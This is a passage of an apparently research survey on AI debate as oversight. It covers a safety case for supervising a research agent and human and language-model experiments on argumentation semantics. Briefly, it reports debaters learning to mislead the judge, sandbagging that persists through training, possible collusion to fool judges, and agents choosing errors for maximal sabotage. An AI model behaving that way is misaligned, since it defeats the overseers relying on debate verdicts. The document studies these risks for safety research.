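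One programming example shows how a bad argument can improve a verdict. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. The critic tests the formula on a row of three points, starting from the middle, and argues that the correct answer is 4 while the formula gives 6. Arcadia's researchers describe this critique as successfully computing a counterexample. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because one step reaches an end and reaching the other end takes four more on average. A weaker critique had calculated 6 for the same case and concluded that the formula happened to match. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after the weaker critique and 0% after the stronger one. An accuracy score would count this as a success for debate, even though the decisive calculation was wrong.

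### What the safety case needs from verdicts

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues imagines a slightly superhuman AI agent doing AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Support from these experiments |
|---|---|
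| Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them | Weak |
| Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases | Partial, in mathematics only |
| Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting upward | Indirect |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | None |

Kenton and colleagues tested the claim about training by matching earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other. Both improved at first, and their win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training. This suggests that their strategies settled, though not necessarily on the best ones. Bob learned to recognise correct solutions when trained with an answer key, so ordinary debate training didn't fully use Bob's abilities.

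Buhl and colleagues also require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters haven't deliberately avoided strategies that would earn more reward. They don't yet know how to obtain one. Experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues in 2026 suggest that debate training may be slow to remove deliberate underperformance, especially when judges are weak or debates are long. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try to win, so systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

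The claim about wrong answers has the strongest experimental support, because adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts useful for longer and made Alice more accurate. But even at her most accurate, she was wrong on about a quarter of the problems. The safety case also requires honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters, whereas Bob learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues accept this as long as Alice's first answer improves, which is a weaker standard.

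The safety case also needs a limit on the judge's systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues have in mind a judge model that imitates human judgement, so both the people and the imitation must be reliable. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements more than those of most models, but their debaters were not trained to win. Obfuscated arguments also remain largely untested in the experiments on trained debaters. In the small test of prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, learning did not start.

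The safety case proposes debating every answer or action during deployment and regularly retraining the system on the results. Retraining would be dangerous if it eventually made the system worse, as it did in the baseline. The stable accuracy in debate is therefore encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues tested it on problems similar to the training problems, not on a changing stream of research tasks.

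The claim about harm depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 1%, about ten will be bad on average. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent chooses those ten to do as much damage as possible. The company would then need to show that sabotage takes well over ten bad actions. At an error rate of 25%, it would have to allow for about 250.

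## Do people accept the arguments that the formal theory accepts?

A judge whose verdicts track argument acceptance gives up a claim when someone raises a sound objection, and accepts it again when someone else defeats the objection. Dung did not base his case for the semantics on observations of how people argue. Later researchers tested whether people reason this way, mostly by having them read a few short arguments rather than listen to debaters.

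### An answered objection still does damage

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) ran the first of these tests in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them six sets of three arguments. One set went roughly like this:

- A: The battery in Alex's car is dead, so the car will stop.
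- B: Alex had the battery changed today, so it works.
- C: The garage was shut today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants read A alone, then A with B, then all three. Each time they rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 at first, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. All three differences are statistically significant.

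Dung's semantics predict the fall from 5.9 to 4.0 and the rise to 5.2. The rating of 4.0 is consistent with fully rejecting A, because the question was about the conclusion, and a reader who has lost the only reason to think the car will stop should be unsure whether it will. The semantics don't predict the gap between 5.9 and 5.2, since A is equally accepted under them at the first and last stages.

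Gradual semantics such as QuAD do predict a gap, because a reply that only weakens an objection restores only part of the claim's strength. Another 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 on its own and 4.1 alongside C, so C was far from a complete refutation. If we rescale these ratings from 0 to 1 and treat them as strengths, QuAD predicts that A should recover about 24% of what it lost, but it recovered 63%. People's ratings therefore fell between the predictions of QuAD and Dung's semantics, although confidence in a conclusion is only a rough measure of an argument's strength.

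Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants set their own doubts aside for the sake of the experiment, until the experimenter raised one objection and they began to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They first repeated the original experiment with 103 people, whose average rating fell from 5.61 for A alone to 5.21 after the reply. A second group saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could surprise them, but their average was about the same, 5.12.

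A third group first read the general rules behind each example, such as that nobody can change a car battery when the garage is shut. These people gave higher ratings at both stages, and the gap remained. Knowing in advance how A might fail should have made them more doubtful at the start and less doubtful at the end. The incomplete recovery is therefore repeatable, but its cause has not been established.

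### Which attacks did the readers see?

People's judgments may be consistent with Dung's theory. B and A's premise that the battery is dead contradict each other, so a reader could conclude that A and B attack each other, and that B and C do too. In that case, the grounded extension is empty, and A belongs to only one of the two preferred extensions. Someone who applied either semantics correctly would have good reason to trust A less at the end than at the beginning.

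Many readers seem to see the supposedly one-way attacks between these arguments as mutual. In pilot studies for their *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume showed Rahwan and colleagues' arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers who specialise in argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the attacks as one-way, while most participants read them as mutual.

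Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that in any such experiment, a mismatch between people's answers and a semantics may only mean that the experimenter drew a different graph from the one the participants had in mind. A debate judge's verdict may differ from the semantics for the same reason.

### Two defenders who contradict each other

When two counterarguments attack the objection to a claim and also attack each other, preferred semantics accepts the claim and grounded semantics does not. Rahwan and colleagues call this pattern floating reinstatement, and they tested it on another 47 people. In one example, the claim is that Cody can't escape by flying, and the objection is that Cody is a bird. The two counterarguments are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat.

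About half the participants saw one argument defending the claim, and the rest saw two defenders that conflicted with each other. Confidence in the claim recovered by about the same amount in both groups, whether or not participants thought one of the conflicting defenders was better. Rahwan and colleagues took this as clear support for preferred semantics.

The support is weaker than that, because grounded semantics also predicts some recovery: the two defenders move the claim from rejected to undecided. Only the similar size of the two recoveries counts against grounded semantics, and with groups of about 23 people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

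Cramer and Guillaume's main experiment was a better test, because participants had to accept each argument, reject it or call it undecided. The 130 University of Luxembourg students read arguments whose attacks the pilot participants had mostly understood as intended. Each student judged the arguments alone, discussed them in a group of three to five, and then judged them alone again.

Sixty of the students saw examples of floating reinstatement. In a scientific example, a 1972 encyclopaedia calls amylase an enzyme and a 2006 article says it is not one. Two studies from 2011 correct the article, but one describes amylase as a biologically active enzyme and the other as an inactive one. All the final answers about the claim and its attacker matched preferred semantics, and none matched grounded semantics. In an example about a calculation tool, 97.5% matched preferred semantics and 2.5% matched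 grounded semantics. In a news example, the figures were 67.5% for preferred and 27.5% for grounded, perhaps because some students refused to believe the claim, that Donald Trump had shot a lion, whatever the arguments.

These are large differences, but the amylase example makes the claim easy to accept. The two later studies disagree about activity but agree that amylase is an enzyme, so a cautious reader could accept the claim because both sources support it. Two witnesses who call each other liars share no such point of agreement. The experiment is good evidence that people don't withhold judgement whenever defenders conflict, but weaker evidence that they reason as preferred semantics prescribes.

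### Three accusers in a circle

Preferred semantics, like grounded semantics, leaves every argument undecided in an odd cycle such as the circle of accusations between Bert, Ernie and Elmo. Suppose all three also call witness B a liar, and B says the same of witness A, who says the train is late. Both semantics then leave all five witnesses undecided.

A semantics called CF2 drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It works through the graph in the direction of the arrows:

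1. Divide the arguments into groups, so that two arguments share a group if one can follow arrows from each to the other. An argument with no such partner is a group of its own.
2. Take a group that no outside argument attacks.
3. Choose a conflict-free set from it that cannot take in another member without a conflict.
4. Delete that group and everything the chosen arguments attack, then repeat with the rest.

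Bert, Ernie and Elmo form the first group. Any two of them conflict, so an extension can contain only one. Each of them attacks B, which is the only attacker of A. There are therefore three extensions, and A belongs to all of them.

Twenty-five students in the Luxembourg experiment saw a scientific example with this structure. The table shows what each semantics implies for the claim in Cramer and Guillaume's three graphs.

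| What attacks the claim's attacker | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 | Most common final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Two arguments that attack each other | undecided | accept | accept | accept |
| Three arguments in a circle | undecided | undecided | accept | accept |

In the circle example, CF2 matched 56% of the final answers about the claim and its attacker, while grounded and preferred semantics matched 12%. The other 32% matched none of the three. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that some students rejected the claim because it rested on a chemistry encyclopaedia from 1962.

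*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that the students also drew the attacks they saw, and slightly more than half drew an arrow from the claim back to its attacker. If the claim and its attacker attack each other, the claim can defend itself, and preferred semantics accepts it just as CF2 does. The example may therefore not have distinguished the two semantics for those students, which is a reason to be careful with this result.

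The other reason is that participants discussed their answers in groups. Before the discussion, CF2 matched 20 of the 50 answers, which is not significantly better than guessing. Afterwards it matched 28. The statistical test treats the 50 later answers as independent, but they came from five groups whose members had just tried to reach a consensus.

In response to the worry about the drawings, Guillaume and colleagues say that students didn't seem to judge from them. Across all three graphs, CF2 predicted 72.4% of the final answers when applied to the graph the experimenters intended, but only 63.6% when applied to each student's own drawing. This partly defends the comparison between semantics, but it is a problem for the idea that people evaluate a graph. Either the students' drawings didn't capture how they understood the arguments, or the students drew one set of attacks but judged by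 something else.

### Harder puzzles and more indecision

Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each in their second experiment, reported in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. They set every argument on an imaginary island to keep participants from using what they already knew. In the arguments, islanders say where treasure is and which other islanders not to trust. The 61 students saw a drawing of the graph beside the text, and again discussed their answers before giving a final one.

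Grounded semantics, which had done so badly in the first experiment, now tied for first place:

| Semantics | Share of final answers predicted |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |

Much of this comes from the choice of graphs. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it 80% of the time without working out any defences. Cramer and Guillaume think the longer and less familiar puzzles led more students to choose "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. They haven't tested this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether students saw the graph or had to draw it.

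Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers often broke rules common to all the semantics, for example by accepting an argument together with its attacker. Of the rest, 22 of 49 never departed from grounded semantics except by breaking such a rule. For the remaining 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of answers, preferred semantics 73.7% and grounded semantics 73.1%. The figure for grounded semantics is low partly because these students were grouped together for departing from it, so CF2's lead over preferred semantics is more informative.

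CF2 did worse than its rivals on one graph, which contained a circle of six islanders, each accusing the next. If the islanders are numbered 1 to 6 around the circle, the natural positions are to believe 1, 3 and 5 or to believe 2, 4 and 6. CF2 also allows believing only 1 and 4, which leaves out 3 and 6 even though their only accusers, 2 and 5, have been discredited. The students' answers fitted the semantics that allow only the two natural positions.

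*An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) introduces SCF2, a semantics designed to remove this fault. SCF2 first deletes any argument that attacks itself, then proceeds like CF2 with one more condition on which sets can be chosen. If neither an argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle, and none of the attackers is accepted, the argument must be accepted. This rules out believing only 1 and 4, and leaves the treatment of Bert, Ernie and Elmo unchanged.

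SCF2 fits the island data better than any earlier semantics, but it corrects a fault that the same data had already exposed. The evidence of that fault comes from two arguments in a single graph. Cramer and van der Torre (2019) call the empirical findings preliminary in *SCF2*, an earlier version of the work. A fair test would need new graphs and new participants.

### Showing readers the graph

If people evaluate arguments by the attacks between them, two texts with the same attacks should get the same pattern of ratings. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested this in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*. Two of their texts have the same attack structure. In one, two historians contradict each other about a painter's only wife, and both contradict a man called Roger, who says the painter had several. In the other, two detectives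 disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict the son of the accused, who says she is innocent.

Ninety-eight students in Belgrade took a short tutorial on attacks, then rated arguments like these on a four-point scale from very weak to very strong. Fifty-seven students saw each text with its graph, and the other 41 saw only the text.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
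| Texts with the same structure get the same pattern of ratings | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| An argument nobody attacks rates above any that somebody attacks | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Adding unrelated arguments leaves the ranking unchanged | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| An argument nobody attacks gets the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

Readers with only the text followed the first principle in a quarter of cases. Some of the departures were reasonable, since a historian who has read a painter's letters may deserve more trust than a detective, and a gradual semantics can represent that with different base strengths. But both groups read the same texts, so the contents cannot explain why the graph made such a difference. Either many readers of the text alone missed the structure, or readers inferred from the graph which answers the experimenters expected.

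A follow-up, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026), only partly replicated the benefit of the graph, which did not extend to the principles the study added, including simple reinstatement. It also reports that people who had no graph did better if they drew one themselves, and that a brief tutorial improved performance on several principles.

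In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, students in Argentina considered whether a diabetic who has lost her insulin may enter an acquaintance's house and take some. Under the formal theory being tested, an argument can withstand an attack if the audience ranks the value it promotes above the attacking argument's value, such as life over property. The students mostly accepted the arguments that promoted the values they cared about, regardless of the attacks they saw between the arguments.

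### Should the theory follow the readers?

Rahwan and colleagues point out that researchers usually defend a semantics with examples whose right answer seems obvious to them, until someone else invents an example where the semantics gives the wrong answer. They would like experiments to supplement these intuitions. Cramer and van der Torre argue for SCF2 both from principles that a rational judge should respect and from its fit with what students did.

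Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that a finding about how people argue doesn't establish how they should. People are bad at reasoning with probabilities, and nobody revises probability theory for that reason. They worry in particular about the principle that, other things being equal, an argument with fewer attackers is better, which some researchers have defended by citing Rahwan and colleagues' experiment. At most, the experiment supports the narrower claim that a given argument is better before it is attacked than after. As a norm, the broader principle would reward people for raising as many objections as possible, including silly ones that anybody could refute.

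This is a practical concern in debate, because a critic has a reason to raise bad objections when the judge marks a claim down for every answered objection.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues give experiments a smaller role, which is to show what kinds of concepts people find natural enough to use. If people think about arguments in degrees, a useful theory should probably include degrees, but deciding how they combine also requires philosophy. This division seems right for judging debates as well. A theory fitted to people's habits could predict which arguments will win their votes. But it could not show that a verdict was mistaken, because the better it fitted the judges, the more of their verdicts it would count as correct by definition.

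### From these readers to a debate judge

The simplest result, that people lower their confidence when they read an objection and raise it again when they read a good reply, probably carries over to debate. The recovery is incomplete, and how much that matters depends on whether the protocol asks the judge for a verdict or a probability. In Rahwan and colleagues' first experiment, the average rating after the reply was still well above the midpoint of the scale, so many participants would presumably have given the same yes-or-no verdict as before the objection. If a protocol rewarded debaters according to the judge's stated probability, the critic would gain from an objection even after the proposer had answered it.

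The findings about cycles are harder to apply to debate. Participants could answer "undecided", which is the correct answer under grounded semantics for most of the island arguments, but a debate judge has to name a winner. The instructions in both of Cramer and Guillaume's experiments also included much of the theory, since they told students to accept an argument, or trust an islander, unless they had a reason not to. In the first experiment, the instructions also told students to ignore their own knowledge, whereas a debate judge who wants the true answer should often use theirs.

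No one wrote these texts to win a debate. They were a few sentences long and mostly on neutral subjects, and the experimenters had tried to make each attack plain, but debaters can bury an attack in a long speech or pretend to have answered it. Participants also had no hidden fact to discover, so we can't tell from their answers whether following the accepted arguments would have made them more accurate.

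A judge also usually works alone, so the closest comparison is with the first answers students gave in Luxembourg, before any discussion. Even with three arguments in a row, where every semantics gives the same result, those first answers about the defended claim did not differ significantly from an even split between accepting it, rejecting it and calling it undecided. A clear majority accepted it only after discussion.

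## Do language models accept the arguments that the formal theory accepts?

In most recent debate experiments, the judge is a language model, so evidence about human readers answers only part of the question. A judge's verdict can depart from argumentation theory at three points. To follow the theory in the ferry debate, a judge would need three abilities:

- Recovering the graph: seeing that Bob's gale warning attacks Alice's harbour log and that her newspaper reports attack the gale warning.
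- Applying the rule: working out from those two attacks that the log is accepted.
- Letting the result decide the verdict: finding for Alice, whatever the judge already believed about ferries and gales.

### Ranking arguments without seeing the graph

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether models could recover the graph and apply the rule in a single task. They used 22 debates, containing 325 arguments and 303 relations, in which people had marked every attack and support. Three were the acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, and the other 19 were short debates from DebatePedia. The researchers removed the relations and listed the arguments in their original order. They then asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) to rank the arguments by logical strength and by how they attack and support one another.

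Sanayei and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each ranking with the one QuAD produces from the full graph. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Some prompts also asked the model to write down the attacks and supports before ranking. The researchers scored the resulting graphs by F1, counting a relation as correct only if the model named both arguments and the right type of relation. The table gives averages over the four models.

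| Prompt | DebatePedia: graph F1 | DebatePedia: rank correlation | *Twelve Angry Men*: graph F1 | *Twelve Angry Men*: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 0.11 | – | 0.11 |
| Three examples of finished rankings | – | 0.29 | – | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one worked example | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
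| Step-by-step reasoning, three worked examples | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

With a plain prompt, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with QuAD's. The best prompt raised the correlation on DebatePedia to 0.46. Another measure, Kendall's τ, rose from 0.09 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the share of argument pairs that the models put in the same order as QuAD rose from about 55% to about 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

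Adding three worked examples to step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation by 0.14 on DebatePedia but by only 0.04 on the play. Some of the gain may be specific to DebatePedia, because all the examples came from there.

Agreement with QuAD was lower on longer debates. With the best prompt, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.28 on the first two acts of the play, which have 39 and 33 arguments, and 0.43 on the third, which has 11. But three acts of one play are weak evidence about the effect of length, and with the plain request the models did no better on the short DebatePedia debates than on the play.

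The order of the arguments also affected the model's judgments. Sanayei and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the same debates in five random orders, without changing which arguments attacked or supported which. QuAD's scores stayed the same, but with the best prompt the model's correlation with them fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. It fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. Some loss is understandable, because a reply is easier to recognise when it comes soon after the argument it answers. The reordering may therefore have made the graph harder to recover without affecting how the model applied the rule.

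The researchers also report biases related to the length and position of individual arguments. With the plain request, the correlation was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 among the second-longest quarter. With the best prompt, it stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 for all four quarters. Across positions, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 with the plain request and from 0.41 to 0.72 with the best prompt. Agreement was higher with the best prompt at every length and position, but it varied with position nearly as much as it did with the plain request.

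These figures are noisy, since a quarter of an average DebatePedia debate is only about three arguments. They show where the models agreed less with QuAD, not whether the models favoured long or early arguments, which is the kind of bias seen in judging experiments.

### Is QuAD's ranking the right answer?

A low correlation counts against a model only if QuAD's ranking is a good standard. Because Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same base strength, their version of QuAD ignores how good each argument is. The models, however, were told to consider logical strength.

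In the debate about random sobriety tests, for example, two arguments tie for last place because other arguments attack them. One cites a US Centers for Disease Control report, which found that alcohol-related crashes were 20% lower in states with sobriety checkpoints. The attack on it is that hardened drinkers won't respond to random tests. Both claims could be true, and a reader asked about logical strength could reasonably rank the report near the top. A model that did so would lose marks even if it had noticed the attack.

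Ties are another problem. Four of the eight arguments in that debate share a score of 0.5 and two share 0.25, so 7 of the 28 possible pairs have no correct order. The models had to put each argument on its own line, so even one that computed QuAD perfectly could not have reproduced the ties.

Sanayei and colleagues defend QuAD partly by citing Vesic and colleagues' Belgrade experiment as evidence that QuAD's principles match human judgement. But in that experiment, people who saw only the text, as the models did, followed the principles less often than people who also saw the graph. Nobody asked people to rank the arguments in the 22 debates, so it is unclear whether an attentive human reader would do better than 0.46.

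### Does a better graph produce a better ranking?

The step-by-step prompts offer a way to separate recovering the graph from applying the rule, because the model writes down a graph and then ranks the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that the two improve together, but their detailed results give only partial support for this. On the play, one worked example raised the average F1 from 0.36 to 0.59 and left the rank correlation almost unchanged. (The 0.59 leaves out Command R+, which produced no valid graph with that prompt, but the pattern is the same for the other three models alone.)

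GPT-4o's results on DebatePedia are clearer still:

| Worked examples | Graph F1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The first example greatly improved the graph but not the ranking, while the other two improved the ranking but not the graph. GPT-4o therefore probably didn't derive its ranking from the graph it had just written. The extra examples may have taught it what a QuAD ranking usually looks like, for instance that attacked arguments go near the bottom. The study doesn't report the results of running QuAD on each model's own graph, which would show how much of the disagreement came from misreading the debate and how much from ignoring the graph.

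The graphs were also easier to recover than many would be in a debate between AI systems. Every argument except the main claim attacks or supports exactly one other, whereas a debater's speech may answer several points at once. An F1 of about 0.7 could still allow many wrong verdicts. If a judge had a 70% chance of reading each attack in a six-statement chain correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would read all five attacks correctly only 17% of the time, and a single misreading can reverse the outcome.

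### Witness puzzles

Steging and colleagues made the argument graph very easy to see in their puzzles, where every attack is a plain sentence such as "Witness Bob says that witness Alice is lying." The standard semantics agree on the answer, and the model only has to say whether to believe the first witness's claim.

The researchers tested seven models that were current in January 2025. They wrote 2,500 puzzles with a single chain of accusations, 100 for each length from 1 to 25 witnesses. They also wrote 2,540 branching puzzles, five for each of their 508 graphs, and made a second version of each branching puzzle by shuffling its sentences. The table reports accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

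| Model | Chains: accuracy | Chains: MCC | Branching: accuracy | Branching: MCC | Shuffled: accuracy | Shuffled: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 0.08 | 75% | 0.21 | 83% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0.48 | 52% | 0.24 | 75% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 0.30 | 46% | 0.14 | 76% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 0.21 | 58% | 0.17 | 79% | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 0.20 | 34% | 0.10 | 62% | 0.07 |
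| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 0.57 | 87% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.32 |

The correct answer is "yes" for 52% of the chains but for only 8.85% of the branching puzzles. Always answering "no" to the branching puzzles would therefore be right 91% of the time, more often than any model in the table. However, that strategy would have an MCC of 0, and the models scored above 0, so they had picked up something about the attacks.

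On chains, the most common mistake was to accept the first witness's claim when the theory rejects it. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 92% of the chains where the theory accepts the claim, but only 51% of those where the theory rejects it. It almost always solved chains of two witnesses but did badly on longer chains with an even number of witnesses. GPT-4o-mini often failed even with two. In one response, it accepted Alice's claim because nobody had backed up Bob's accusation, although nobody had backed up Alice either and the instructions were to believe any witness whom nobody accuses.

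GPT-4o made another kind of mistake on the four-witness puzzle about the late train. Bob and Charlie accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. GPT-4o followed the chain from Alice to Charlie to Dan and concluded that Alice's claim stood because Dan had accused Charlie. It did not account for Bob's accusation, which no one had answered. When the same statements appeared in the order Dan, Charlie, Bob, Alice, GPT-4o accounted for Bob's accusation and correctly rejected Alice's claim.

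Shuffling had a similar effect on GPT-4o across the whole test. Its accuracy on puzzles where the claim stands fell from 95% to 76%, while its accuracy on the rest rose from 48% to 75%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered "no" more often, but this hurt it: its accuracy fell from 79% to 35% where the claim stands and rose from 88% to 95% where it falls. (These shares follow from the published accuracy figures. The paper's tables for the chains and the unshuffled branching puzzles have precision and recall the wrong way round.)

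Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to presuppose the first statement it reads. Shuffling the statements usually moves the main claim away from the top, which would explain why GPT-4o then accepted it less often. Shuffling changes none of the attacks, so a model that applied the rule correctly would have given the same answers.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better. It solved all 75 chains it was given, three of each length. The researchers then gave it 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered wrongly, and it solved 91.6% of them. All 22 of its mistakes were on claims it should have rejected. Most of the judges that Elasky and colleagues studied erred in the same direction.

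The answer key for these puzzles is also open to question. The instructions were to believe a witness "unless there is testimony that they are lying." Read literally, this rule doesn't allow reinstatement. If Bob accuses Alice, the first witness, a literal reader would answer "no" even if Carol then discredits Bob. This reading can't explain why GPT-4o believed too many witnesses, but it could explain some of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed too few.

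### Teaching models the rule

A developer could train a model to apply the rule instead of relying on prompts. In *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models to compute the extensions of argument graphs under different semantics. Models trained on explanations of how to compute each answer generalised better than models trained only on questions and answers. Grounded semantics suits this kind of training because a model can compute it step by step by repeating a short routine. But the models were given the graphs, so they were not trained to find the attacks in a debate.

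Developers can also leave the computation to a program. In *ABDA-NL*, a symbolic engine computes the grounded labels while a language model handles the language. *GRASP* (2026) ranks the arguments in a graph by a fixed procedure.

### What models can do in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2025 tests on 2026 models, and the older results probably understate what current models can do. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026), which tests 18 models on 1,440 problems divided equally among twelve tasks. A program computes or checks the answers.

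The problems use ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments from premises and rules. An attack can target a premise, a conclusion, or the step between them, and some attacks fail if their target is stronger. Most problems consist of symbols, such as a premise called ko9 and a rule that leads from ko9 to ls2. A model might have to say whether each of six claims is justified, overruled or undecided under grounded semantics.

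Four of the tasks are relevant to the first two abilities. The table shows the share of problems that each of five models solved completely at its highest tested reasoning setting.

| Model | Turn a description into premises and rules | Find statuses under grounded semantics | Find accepted claims under a stated semantics | Predict which statuses an update changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.2% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
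| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.5% | 32.5% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 34.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.2% | 15.8% | 13.3% | 5.0% |

A problem counts as solved only if the whole answer is right. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 97.1 out of 100 on finding statuses under grounded semantics, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 89.7. Gemini therefore gets nearly everything right even when it fails a problem. Wrong answers were more common for undecided claims and for claims that took more steps to derive.

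The last column is especially relevant to tracking, because a verdict that tracks acceptance must change when, and only when, the argument's status changes. In this task, the model reads a theory and an update, then must name every claim whose status changes and give its new status. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually succeeded, but only three of the 18 models solved more than a quarter of these problems.

In another task, models had to explain why a claim is not justified. They had to find each point where the claim's support fails and identify what defeats it there. If the attacking argument was itself under attack, they also had to say why it survives. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a complete explanation for 57.5% of these problems. A judge with the same weakness might often reach the verdict the theory supports but give a faulty reason for it.

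Results also varied with the theory's rule for comparing the strength of arguments. Across all twelve tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of problems where strength depends on the last uncertain step of an argument, but 71.8% of those where it depends on the weakest part of the argument. The two groups contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but it suggests that a judge that reads conclusions well may still overlook a weak early premise.

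These are the most recent figures, but they provide little evidence of how well models read a debate. For the first column, models read a controlled description written for the test, whereas a debater might bury or disguise an attack in a speech. The benchmark also excludes Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the checking program's results as the reward. The share of new problems it solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from the six tasks that require changing a theory, for example by adding something that defeats an accepted claim or rescues a rejected one. Success rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on those tasks, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on the six that involve analysing a theory.

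The same training might improve debaters more than judges, because a debater's work resembles changing a theory and a judge's resembles analysing one. However, the result comes from a single training run with one small model. Constructing an attack is also easier in the benchmark than in a debate, because the model can often add a new premise or rule without evidence that it is true.

### Letting the result decide the verdict

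The witness puzzles and the symbolic problems don't test the third ability, because a model has no prior information about ko9 or about whether Alice's train is late, and so has no opinion that could conflict with the accepted argument. A judge in a debate about mathematics or the history of a technology often has such an opinion.

Some indirect evidence comes from Belief-R, one of the tests that Deveci and colleagues used to see whether the training carried over to ordinary language. It tests whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence calls for it. Qwen3.5-4B almost never did, either before or after training. The training made the model better at working with formal arguments but no more willing to change its answer. Larger models may behave differently.

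In some 2024 debates, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge had disregarded a sound objection. It is hard to identify which ability failed, because three different explanations fit the same verdict. The judge may not have recognised the objection as an attack on the winner's argument. It may have recognised the attack but failed to work out that the argument was defeated. Or it may have worked this out but ruled on its own opinion of the answer.

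No published study appears to compare judges' verdicts in two-debater oversight experiments with what a formal semantics implies for the same transcripts. Sanayei and colleagues come closest because they use real arguments, but their models rank many arguments instead of choosing a winner. Steging and colleagues ask for a yes-or-no decision, but no one argues with the model about it.

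## Can the verdict be computed from an argument graph instead?

A program can supply two of the three abilities a judge needs. Once someone has drawn the argument graph, software can apply a semantics without error and report the result regardless of anyone's beliefs about the topic. A language model would still have to read the debate, list the arguments and their relations, and estimate base strengths if the semantics uses them. The verdict is then guaranteed to track acceptance in the graph the model extracted, but that graph may not match the debate.

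### One model argues both sides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind, called ArgLLM, to decide whether factual claims are true:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
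2. The model rates how compelling each argument is, and the ratings become base strengths. The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
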